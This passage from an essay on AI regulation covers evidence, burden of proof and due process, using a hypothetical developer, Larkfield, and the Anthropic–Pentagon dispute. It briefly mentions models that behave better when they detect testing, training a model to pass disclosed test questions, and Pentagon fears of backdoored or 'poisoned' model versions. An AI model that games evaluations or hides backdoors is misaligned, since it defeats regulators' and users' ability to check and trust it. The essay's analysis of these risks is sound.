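All of this assumes the tests err independently. Suppose both tests count an attack as a break-in even when the model has correctly recognised the target as fake. A careful developer whose model attacks such targets will fail both tests. If all the false alarms come from that flaw, a second positive adds nothing and the probability stays near 32%. If half of them do, it rises to about 44%, far below the 81% for independent tests. Shared flaws can also hide violators, because a model that recognises one test and behaves well may recognise the other too. The regulator should therefore vary the method, by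 inspecting records or interviewing staff, instead of buying a second version of the same test.

The starting figure of 5% matters just as much, and it applies only to a developer about which the regulator knows nothing else. The engineer's letter gives the regulator more reason to suspect Larkfield than a randomly chosen company. If the letter alone made a breach 30% likely, one positive test would raise that to about 79%. But no test can establish how far to trust an engineer who left after a quarrel over pay, so the regulator has to judge that itself.

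New evidence can also reverse an estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Norman Fenton and Martin Neil's model of the case of Sally Clark, an English mother convicted of murdering her two baby sons. In the model, the probability of guilt was about 8% before the medical evidence. Signs of bruising, and no signs of earlier illness, raised it to 70%. It fell below 0.5% after evidence emerged during her appeal that one of the boys had been ill. A regulator that has heard only from Larkfield's critics could be just as badly wrong.

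### Why many people reject liability on statistics alone

Many philosophers and lawyers think that a high probability isn't always enough to hold someone liable, even if the regulator has estimated it correctly. In 1977, L. J. Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets and nobody can identify who paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, which is enough to meet the usual civil standard of proof. Yet it would be absurd if the organisers could sue any spectator and win, including the 499 who paid.

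A higher standard of proof doesn't remove the problem. In a version by Charles Nesson, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard. A prisoner chosen at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people would refuse to convict on that figure alone. Legal theorists call this the proof paradox.

They disagree about the explanation. Some epistemologists argue that a verdict requires knowledge, and that high probability alone never amounts to knowledge. Before the draw, we don't know that a lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. Alex Stein argues that evidence must survive scrutiny of the individual case, and the rodeo's attendance figures contain nothing about a particular spectator's conduct that the spectator could dispute. Dale Nance asks instead whether the evidence is as complete as a conscientious investigation would make it. Defenders of the probability approach can accept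 Nance's point by lowering their estimate when evidence that ought to exist is missing.

A regulator could easily run into the paradox. Suppose 60% of the developers that hire a certain testing contractor have broken the rules, and Larkfield hires the same contractor. If the regulator fined Larkfield for that reason alone, it would be blaming Larkfield for what other companies did. It would also give those companies no reason to follow the rules, since they would be fined for using the contractor whether or not they complied.

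Results from Larkfield's own model are better evidence for a fine. They are uncertain too, but they would probably have been different if Larkfield had built a safer model. The objection is also weaker for measures that don't involve blame, such as a short quarantine for everyone arriving from a city with an outbreak. By the same reasoning, the regulator could use the 60% figure to decide which developers to inspect first.

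### How wrongful fines weaken deterrence

Fining compliant developers reduces their incentive to comply. Let q1 be the chance that a guilty developer receives a sanction, q0 the chance that an innocent one does, and S the size of the sanction. A developer that complies pays the cost of compliance plus an average of q0 × S in wrongful sanctions. A developer that breaks the rules avoids the cost of compliance but pays an average of q1 × S in sanctions. Complying is therefore cheaper only if compliance costs less than (q1 − q0) × S.

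With the earlier figures of 60%, 10% and a €15 million fine, the limit is €7.5 million. It falls to €6 million if the regulator fines 20% of compliant developers, or if it still fines 10% of them but catches only 50% of violators. The economist Ivan Png set out this equivalence in 1986.

The regulator could restore the original incentive by raising the fine to €18.75 million. But a compliant developer would then pay €3.75 million on average, up from €1.5 million, and some developers might decide the market wasn't worth entering. Others might pay for far more testing than they need to, just to avoid a wrongful fine, especially when a rule requires only "adequate" safeguards.

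*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested Png's argument in two laboratory experiments. Participants could steal money from each other, and the experimenters varied the chances of punishing an honest participant and of letting a thief go. Both errors weakened deterrence, but wrongful punishment weakened it more. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected utility of stealing constant, so it may reflect ordinary risk aversion more than resentment of injustice. In *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), participants could contribute to a common fund or free-ride on others, and the two errors did equal damage. Laboratory games are a weak guide to how a company with lawyers and investors will behave, but both results support Png's basic argument.

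Henrik Lando objected in 2006 that the argument fails when the authorities are wrong about who committed an offence. Suppose an AI agent has attacked a bank, and the regulator wrongly blames Larkfield's. Larkfield runs that risk whether or not it tests its own model, so the risk gives it no reason to skip the tests. His objection applies when a real incident has an unknown culprit, but not when the regulator mistakes good testing for bad, because Larkfield has then paid for the tests and may still be fined.

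Even if the two errors weaken deterrence equally, they may not be equally harmful. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) argue that when punishment itself imposes a loss on society, wrongful convictions do more harm than wrongful acquittals, because they add that loss to the weakened deterrence. For AI developers, this is a stronger argument against mistaken withdrawals than against mistaken fines, because a fine mostly moves money from the company to the state, while a withdrawal takes a useful service away from everyone who relied on it.

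Kaplow argues that the best standard of proof for a penalty has almost nothing to do with whether the defendant is probably guilty. Lowering the standard raises the expected fine for both harmful and harmless conduct. The regulator should therefore compare the harm this deters with the harmless activity it discourages, an effect Kaplow calls chilling.

To adapt Kaplow's figures, suppose a lower threshold would deter five reckless releases. Each would have earned its developer €105 million and done €300 million of harm to others, so deterring all five is worth €975 million. The lower threshold is worth adopting if it also deters 60 harmless products worth €11 million each, a loss of €660 million, but not if it deters 100, a loss of €1.1 billion.

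The formula F / (F + M) leaves out these effects because it takes the cases in front of the regulator as given. A stricter standard of proof can even lead to more wrongful fines. If it makes fines rarer, more developers will take risks, more incidents will occur, and the resulting investigations will bring more innocent companies under suspicion. Kaplow admits that a regulator would rarely have the data to calculate the best threshold in this way. For fines, F / (F + M) is therefore at most a rough guide, and a regulator should also consider how developers will respond to its standard.

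### Licences as bets

So far the regulator has had to produce the evidence itself. Singh and colleagues instead describe a system where developers stake money on their own compliance. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the developer can earn from its service, up to a fixed cap, based on its test results. The regulator designs the menu so that every compliant developer can find at least one licence that is profitable on average, while violators cannot expect to recover the fee with any licence and so choose to stay out.

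Suppose a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests. Larkfield pays a fee of €10 million and receives a licence initially worth the same amount. The licence gains 5% in value each time the model refuses a dangerous request and loses 45% each time the model complies. If the model refuses exactly 90% of requests, Larkfield breaks even on average, because nine gains of 5% balance one loss of 45%. The licence gains an average of 2.5% per test if the model refuses 95% of requests, and loses an average of 2.5% if it refuses 85%.

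These small differences have a large combined effect. If the model refuses 190 of 200 requests, the licence is worth about €269 million or the cap, whichever is lower. If it refuses 180, the licence is worth about €420,000. Larkfield could choose a licence with larger gains and losses, but no licence would earn it a profit on average with a failing model.

A failing model may still do well by chance, but the cap limits how often. If the cap is €250 million, a violator has at most a 4% chance of reaching it. If the chance were higher, the licence would be worth more on average than the €10 million fee, which the menu's design rules out.

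Singh and colleagues tried this with two image classifiers that distinguished land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could rely on the background instead of the bird. The rule prohibited this. The better model's licence grew to the cap of 250 units, while the licence of the model that relied on the background never recovered the 15-unit fee. The difference came mainly from unusual photographs, such as water birds on land, which suggests that a regulator should include many hard cases in its tests.

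The mechanism can classify every developer correctly only if any random mixture of failing results also fails, as described earlier. A set of failing results that meets this condition and includes its own boundary is called a credal set. A rule about an average meets the condition. If one of Larkfield's models refuses 80% of dangerous requests and another refuses 88%, no mixture of the two can refuse more than 88%. But a developer can game a rule that sets a minimum for each group of users, as in the earlier example of the medical models, and can often game fairness rules too.

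In another experiment, a regulator checked a service against three forbidden patterns of results, one at a time. A developer that switched at random among all three got a licence, because the mixture didn't look much like any one of them. The developer did not get a licence when the regulator also tested against mixtures.

Singh and colleagues suggest replacing a rule that developers can game with a similar one that they can't, such as one based on a weighted average across groups. For the medical models, such a rule would be easier to enforce but would no longer protect women. If the regulator only required an average accuracy above 60% across both groups, the model that is right half the time for women would pass with 70%.

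The theory also assumes that developers know whether they comply and care only about their average profit. A small company might refuse a good bet because one unlucky set of tests would bankrupt it. A reckless company might accept a bad bet because it expects to profit in ways the licence doesn't control, such as using the model internally. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, a violator can pass the regulator's tests and win the bet without cheating. The scheme therefore doesn't solve evaluation awareness, though it does give a developer that knows its model is unsafe a reason not to take the bet.

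### Making the developer prove safety first

An ordinary licensing system puts the burden of proof on the developer more directly. The report *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system for the most capable AI models. Under what it calls "approval regulation", a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until it has shown a regulator through experiments that the product is safe. In the United States, types of aircraft need this kind of approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, and drugs need it from the Food and Drug Administration.

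The history of drug regulation shows why people find it attractive to make companies supply the proof. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The regulator had only 60 days to object, and could not test whether drugs worked. A 1962 law gave it 180 days and required trials of safety and effectiveness.

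*Certified Safe* would apply a similar process to any model whose training needs more than a set amount of computing power:

1. Before training starts, the developer describes the model, estimates what it will be able to do, and agrees to safety and security measures. It needs the regulator's permission to begin.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
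3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.

The main argument for making a developer such as Larkfield prove its compliance is that the developer holds most of the evidence. Any gap in the testing records would count against Larkfield, which could have kept better records. The regulator can also act before anyone gets hurt, without accusing Larkfield of anything.

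Shifting the burden of proof is different from changing the threshold. Suppose the regulator would ban any model that is more than 10% likely to be dangerous. Under a licensing system, Larkfield has to show that the figure is no higher than 10%. If both sides have the same evidence, the result is the same either way, so Kaplow treats the default as immaterial in his basic analysis. In practice the evidence will differ, because a developer that needs a licence has a strong reason to produce it. The developer also has a reason to leave out unfavourable evidence, so the regulator still needs to choose some of the tests and see any failed results.

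A common objection is that nobody can prove a negative. Larkfield can show that its model behaved well in 500 exercises, but not that the model will never break into a computer. Even to be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. Those runs would be much weaker evidence if the model could detect that it was being tested.

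Supporters can reply that aircraft and drug regulators don't demand proof of perfect safety either, only evidence that a product meets the specific requirements they set. That is a good answer if the regulator knows what to require. For AI, *Certified Safe* itself lists choosing the requirements, and designing reliable experiments to test them, among the main unsolved problems. Until regulators make progress on both, they could grant licences that give false reassurance, or refuse nearly everything because no evidence seems good enough.

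Another objection is that licensing favours companies that are already large. If an application costs €20 million, a developer with €2 billion in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue to apply, while Larkfield might not be able to apply. An established company also benefits from each month a rival waits for a licence. Regulators may not notice this damage, because it is hard to count products that companies never built.

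*Certified Safe* tries to limit the problem by exempting models that use little computing power. The companies still covered already spend huge amounts on training, so testing would add proportionally less to their costs. But the paper concedes that computing power may be a poor way to pick out dangerous models, because a low limit would catch harmless ones and better training methods could make a small model dangerous. The government could also pay for some of the tests or set itself a deadline for decisions. These measures would help small developers, but someone would still have to pay for the testing.

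Licensing can also miss the models that matter most, because a developer might use an unlicensed model internally without selling it. *Certified Safe* identifies this as a serious enforcement problem. The regulator would have to find out about this use and prove it, much as it would without licensing.

### Refusing a first licence and revoking an existing one

Larkfield loses an opportunity if a regulator refuses its first application. Revoking a licence Larkfield has held for two years does more damage, because the company may have to dismiss staff and break contracts, and its customers have to replace a service they had good reason to rely on. Suppose a mistaken refusal would cost €50 million and a mistaken revocation €200 million, while allowing a dangerous model to operate would cause €450 million of harm in either case. The threshold probability that the model is dangerous is then 10%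 for refusing the licence and about 31% for revoking it.

This doesn't always make revocation harder to justify. A model with millions of users can do more harm than one nobody uses yet, so M may be higher too. If M rises to €1,800 million, the threshold for revocation is back at 10%. The regulator should also have better evidence by then, because it can look at what the model did in use.

The reasons for putting the burden of proof on the developer are weaker in a revocation. Larkfield has already satisfied the regulator, and it would be unfair to make the company start again whenever someone voiced a doubt. As a reasonable compromise, the regulator would first have to show that something has changed, such as the discovery of a new kind of attack or of a false statement in the original application. Larkfield would then have to show that its model is still safe, because the company holds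 most of the evidence.

Kaplow also notes that revoking a licence is often partly a penalty for past misbehaviour, whereas refusing a first application usually isn't. The low threshold for a precaution is appropriate if the regulator revokes Larkfield's licence because new tests show the model is dangerous. But if it revokes the licence because Larkfield lied in its application, it is condemning the company and should have the stronger proof required for a penalty. When both reasons apply, the regulator can suspend the licence on the evidence of danger and decide separately whether Larkfield lied.

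Licences that expire after a fixed period avoid some of these difficulties. Larkfield would know from the start that it had to prove its case again every two years, and could plan its contracts around that. But the shorter the period, the harder it would be for Larkfield to persuade customers and investors to depend on it.

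## What process does American law require before a developer is penalised or excluded?

If an American regulator revoked Larkfield's licence, Larkfield's lawyers would probably start with the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Companies count as persons for this purpose. A court first asks whether the government has taken away a liberty or property interest that the Constitution protects. If it has, the court then decides how much notice the government owed, what kind of hearing, and whether the hearing had to take place before the government acted.

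### What a developer must stand to lose

A company isn't entitled to a hearing just because it hoped for something from the government. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university in Wisconsin declined to renew David Roth's one-year teaching contract without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that the university owed him no hearing because the contract promised him a job for only one year, so he had no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to a second.

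Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this reasoning to a possible licensing system for AI models. They advise lawmakers to specify when a developer's entitlement begins, because a company might argue that its spending before training had already created one. They also suggest licences that lapse unless the developer renews them, so that the entitlement does not last indefinitely. Larkfield should therefore be wary of a two-year licence, because once it expired the company might have no constitutional right to a hearing about the next one.

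A licence still in force gets much stronger protection. Georgia used to suspend the driving licence of any uninsured driver involved in an accident who didn't put up money to cover the possible damages, whoever had caused it. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court said Georgia had to hold a hearing first, but only on whether there was a "reasonable possibility" that the driver would be liable. A prior hearing therefore needn't be a trial, because this standard requires far less than proof of fault.

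Mark and Scher think a court might require a similar hearing on a developer's fault before the developer lost its licence. They are less sure how *Bell* would apply if the regulator relied on what a model can do rather than on fault. Even then, Larkfield could dispute the facts, such as whether the nine break-ins happened as the regulator described.

### How much process is enough?

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute about stopping a man's disability benefits, the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much process the government owes:

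1. How important is the private interest at stake?
2. How likely is the existing procedure to produce a mistake, and how much would extra safeguards help?
3. How important is the government's interest, and how much would the extra safeguards burden it?

Suppose a federal regulator plans to suspend Larkfield's licence for two weeks because of the nine break-ins. Larkfield asks for five days to read the test logs and reply in writing. The first factor favours Larkfield, since the model is its only product and customers may not come back. The second also favours Larkfield, because its engineers may be the only people who would notice that the instructions in some exercises seemed to give the model permission to break in. A written reply could catch that mistake within days, whereas a full trial with witnesses would take months and might add little. The third factor favours the regulator, because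 the model stays in use while Larkfield writes its reply.

Invented figures show how the factors interact. Suppose 30% of such suspensions would be mistaken, and a reply from the developer would let the regulator catch a third of those mistakes without ever leading it to drop a correct suspension. If a mistaken suspension costs $40 million, hearing the developer first saves an average of $4 million per case. Suppose the models in the other 70% of cases each do $1 million of harm a day. A five-day delay then costs an average of $3.5 million per case, which is less than the saving, so the regulator should hear the developer before suspending.

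At $2 million of harm a day, the delay would cost $7 million, and the regulator should act before holding a hearing. But if Larkfield could find the same mistakes in two days, the delay would cost only $2.8 million, and a short prior hearing would again be the better choice. A regulator that needs to act quickly should therefore consider a shorter prior hearing before deciding to go without one.

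Courts weigh the factors without figures like these. They start from the normal rule that the hearing comes first, and the government has to justify an exception.

### When a public label counts

An official might also damage Larkfield's reputation without taking away a licence, for example by calling the company a "security risk". Under the "stigma-plus" test used by American courts, such a label can require a hearing only if it comes with some further loss.

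The test grew out of two Supreme Court cases. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in every liquor shop in a town forbidding sales to a particular woman for a year. The Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the police had circulated a flyer that named a man as an active shoplifter, and the Court rejected his claim. It explained that the notices in the earlier case had not only embarrassed the woman but also taken away her right to buy alcohol.

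Federal judges in Washington accept two kinds of "plus". One is a loss of legal rights, such as automatic exclusion from a category of government contracts. The other is a stigma so severe that it largely shuts a company out of its line of business. Two rulings from August 2026 reached opposite results because the companies relied on different kinds.

### Hesai and the evidence it never saw

Hesai is a Chinese company that makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distances and help cars drive themselves. Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, and the Secretary added Hesai on 31 January 2024. Hesai sued in May. In October, while the case was still undecided, the Secretary removed Hesai from the list and immediately relisted it, citing additional reasons and new evidence. Hesai saw the record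 only after the decision was final.

A trial judge upheld Hesai's listing in 2025. The judge didn't decide whether the Secretary should have heard from Hesai first, holding that any failure to do so was harmless. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed that decision on 18 August 2026 in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*.

On the first step, the government didn't dispute that the label hurt Hesai's reputation. The "plus" was that a listing also bars a company from contracts with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and from grants and loans from the Department of Energy. The government objected that Hesai hadn't named any contract it wanted, but the court replied that the injury was losing the right to compete on equal terms. Similarly, nobody had asked the woman in *Constantineau* whether she planned to buy alcohol.

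The court relied on its earlier cases about foreign terrorist organisations to decide what process the government owed. In 2001, in a case brought by the National Council of Resistance of Iran, it had held that the State Department must tell an organisation when it has tentatively decided to designate it, disclose the unclassified evidence and allow a reply, at least in writing. In 2010 the court added that the organisation must be able to see and answer that evidence, not just submit its own. In *Ralls* (2014) it applied the same rules to a business whose purchase of four other companies the President had blocked. The government can hardly owe a company that makes car parts less process than it owes a group it suspects of terrorism.

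The Secretary argued that national security made prior notice unnecessary. The D.C. Circuit accepted that security can justify keeping classified evidence secret, but it required a "particularized" reason, not just a general appeal to national security, for postponing the affected party's chance to reply.

The Secretary also argued, more specifically, that companies with advance warning might hide their links to the Chinese government, for example by moving assets into new firms. But the Secretary hadn't explained how a warning would lead Hesai, a publicly traded company, to do so, and Hesai had known of the government's interest since January. The court contrasted this with a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning because the owner could have moved or hidden it. By that reasoning, a regulator with evidence that Larkfield was about to delete its test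 logs would have a much better case for acting without warning than one that only cited national security.

The government also argued that notice wouldn't have changed anything, because Hesai hadn't identified any evidence it would have submitted. The court refused to assume this, because when an agency completely fails to follow a required procedure, the error isn't harmless "if there is any uncertainty at all" about its effect. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on the government. The rule is generous to Hesai, which had seen the record by the time of the appeal and could have explained what was wrong with it. But it is probably sensible, because an official who hasn't yet decided is easier to persuade than one defending a decision in court.

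Hesai's victory was limited. The court sent the case back for the Secretary to follow the right procedure, but left the listing in place in the meantime, as it had done with the terrorist designations. The Secretary had also published a new list in June 2026 that included Hesai. If Larkfield depended on government customers, a victory like this might come too late to save it.

The right to see the evidence is limited too, because it covers only unclassified material. A regulator's tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons may well be classified, in which case Larkfield might learn its score but not what the model did wrong. Even if the tests are unclassified, a regulator could reasonably worry that a developer would train its model to pass any questions the regulator disclosed. *Hesai* doesn't settle that problem. One compromise would be to disclose the logs of the failed runs and keep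 the rest of the test secret.

### Why DJI lost

DJI, a Chinese drone maker, was on the same list and had also received no advance notice. The same laws excluded it from government contracts. Yet four days before the Hesai ruling, the D.C. Circuit rejected DJI's due process claim in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), in an opinion by the same judge.

DJI's lawyers relied only on the second kind of "plus", a stigma that largely shuts a company out of its business. They mentioned the ban on defence contracts but didn't develop an argument from it, so the court treated the point as forfeited. DJI could show that it had lost two big customers and that several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. But by its own account it was still the market leader after years on the list, and one expert put its share of the global consumer market at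 90%. The court contrasted DJI with a dairy company that won a case in 1980. Nearly all of that company's business came from government contracts, so an official finding that it "lacked integrity" had effectively closed it down.

The two rulings are therefore consistent, and *DJI* doesn't mean that a company on the list has no right to notice. They suggest that a developer's rights depend heavily on the consequences the government attaches to a label. If federal law bars Larkfield from contracts because of the label, Larkfield should get notice and a chance to reply. If officials only issue a warning, Larkfield must show that the warning has nearly ruined it to get the same protection. That would be hard for a developer with millions of subscribers, but a company with twelve employees and a few hospital customers might be able to show it.

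*DJI* also shows why the chance to reply matters. A court reviewing this kind of decision asks whether there was "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, rather than whether the government was probably right. The Secretary had concluded that DJI was receiving help from the Chinese government, relying on a news article about the benefits that came with the company's official status. DJI's lawyers said it had never received any help through that status, but the D.C. Circuit found the article sufficient. A developer may have little chance of overturning an agency's view of the facts in court, so it needs to present its case before the agency decides.

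DJI won on one point. The Secretary had blacked out the entire explanation for finding that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and the trial judge had relied on other material in the record instead. The appeals court said judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the agency's own reasons, and told the lower court to reconsider. Under that rule, a regulator that suspended Larkfield's model because of the nine break-ins couldn't later use the engineer's letter to defend the suspension, unless it had relied on the letter at the time.

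### Who may impose a fine?

A fine takes property, so Larkfield would have a right to notice and a hearing before it had to pay. It may also have a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in "Suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, accused the fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors. It could have sued him in federal court, but instead tried the case before its own judge. The SEC then reviewed that judge's decision and ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay $300,000. In such proceedings the agency both brings and decides the case, and a court reviewing the outcome must usually accept the agency's findings of fact.

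In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC violated the Seventh Amendment by imposing civil penalties for securities fraud in its own tribunal, without a jury. The decision rested mainly on the purpose of the penalty. A penalty meant to punish or deter requires a jury, but money that only restores what victims have lost may not. The European Court of Human Rights similarly considers a penalty's purpose when it decides whether a charge is criminal. The justices also noted that the SEC's case closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim, which American juries have always heard.

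An exception for "public rights" lets Congress leave some matters entirely to agencies, such as tax collection, immigration and public benefits. The exception's limits are unclear. If a federal AI regulator fined Larkfield for lying about its safety tests, the case would look much like Jarkesy's. If it fined Larkfield for inadequate testing, Larkfield would argue that the case resembled a traditional negligence claim, while the regulator would argue that it was applying a new technical standard that no common-law jury had considered.

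Justice Sotomayor warned in her dissent in *Jarkesy* that the ruling threatened more than 200 statutes. The Court has since limited the ruling's effect. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million, and Verizon $47 million, for failing to protect their customers' location data. On 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*, eight of the nine justices held that the FCC could issue these orders without a jury.

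The Court reasoned that the FCC's orders didn't oblige anyone to pay. The FCC can't seize a company's assets, charge interest on an unpaid fine, or hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. If the company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury then hears the whole case as if the FCC had never found anything. The companies said the orders damaged their reputations in the meantime. The Court answered that any lawsuit can do that, and that such damage has never been a reason to require a jury earlier.

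The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that at least eleven other federal statutes use similar procedures, and that Congress could copy them. An AI regulator could investigate Larkfield, hear its reply and propose a fine, but Larkfield could refuse to pay until the government had convinced a jury. This would give Larkfield more protection than European human rights law, which lets a regulator impose a large fine as long as a court can fully review it afterwards.

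The disadvantage is that more violations may go unpunished. Companies now know they can ignore the FCC's orders, and the Justice Department may lack the staff or the inclination to pursue every company that does. Another option is to let the company choose between a quick agency decision and a trial. The Congressional Research Service thinks *AT&T* gives that idea some support.

Neither ruling offers much guidance on precautionary measures. American courts have traditionally not needed a jury to order people to stop doing something. So if a regulator only wants Larkfield to pause its model, the dispute will probably be about notice and timing.

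### Fines in California and New York

The Seventh Amendment binds only the federal government, so *Jarkesy* doesn't directly control the states. But both of the main state laws on advanced AI have courts impose their largest penalties.

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its penalties apply only to "large frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Larkfield would be exempt. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish required documents, failing to report a serious safety incident, and making false statements about catastrophic risk. A false statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Only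 the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, and must sue to do so.

A large developer also violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. This makes some violations much easier to prove. If a developer promises six weeks of testing in its framework and does two, the state only has to prove how long the testing lasted, not that two weeks were inadequate. The drawback is that a cautious legal department will promise as little as possible.

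SB 53 puts more of the burden of proof on developers accused of punishing whistleblowers. A covered employee has to show only that a protected report probably contributed to a punishment such as dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the usual civil standard and the criminal one, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That makes sense, because the developer knows its own motives and holds the personnel files.

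New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law but takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it closer still. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The state attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A developer that reports on the tenth day could comply in California but owe a penalty in New York.

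New York also lets a regulator impose some penalties itself. Large developers must file with the state's Department of Financial Services a statement about their ownership and contacts. The department can charge them $1,000 a day for failing to file it or to correct false information. A year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the rule covers. Under the *Mathews* factors, a simple procedure would probably be enough, such as a letter and a chance to reply, because the sum is small and it is easy to check whether a company has filed a form.

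The federal government could still challenge both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them prime targets of an executive order by President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

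## Why did two courts disagree about the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic?

In 2026 two federal courts applied these rules to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded from military work as a "supply chain risk". On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The rulings conflicted partly because the courts were applying different statutes, but the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted and whether it could exclude Anthropic before giving it a hearing.

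### From a contract dispute to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and attack a target without a human decision. These limits were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

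That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The dispute then escalated within nine days:

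- **24 February 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or else invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused in a public statement.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to apply the label. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
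- **2 March:** Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo describing the risk.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal determination.
- **4 March:** Anthropic received the notice, which gave it thirty days to appeal. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon relied on Section 3252, a law about military purchasing, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under the 2018 Act, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The formal measures were narrower than the announcements on social media. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon's letter under the 2018 Act covered only the Pentagon's own procurement.

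Officially, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a precaution, not as a penalty for breaking a rule. Anthropic had refused a new contract term, which it was entitled to do, and the Pentagon predicted that the company might interfere with military systems in future.

The case still matters for developers that regulators suspect of a breach. Officials acted on incomplete evidence about a model that Anthropic understood far better than they did. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, which is more than most fines. A regulator that suspected Larkfield of hiding a dangerous model would also have to decide whether to ask the company first, and a court would have to decide how far to trust the regulator's judgment.

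### What Anthropic could have explained

Michael's memo was the only risk analysis behind the label. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits. He also warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain backdoors.

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector work. The government did not dispute their account of how a new version of Claude reaches the military:

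1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it over to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security. They also give it prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.
3. If the model passes, the Pentagon puts it into use. The model is then static, which means that it doesn't change on its own. Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it.
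4. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests and needs the Pentagon's approval.

Anthropic therefore couldn't switch Claude off during an operation. Claude's behavior couldn't drift either, because it wasn't learning from new data. To sabotage the military, Anthropic would have had to hide a flaw in a model before delivering it and get that flaw past the Pentagon's tests.

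The government changed its argument as the case went on. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that the Pentagon's true concern was a "poisoned" future version, not real-time access. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to single it out.

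Anthropic could have corrected this mistake in a short letter if the Pentagon had held a hearing first. But Anthropic learned the factual basis for the label only after it had sued, and by then Hegseth had publicly called the decision final.

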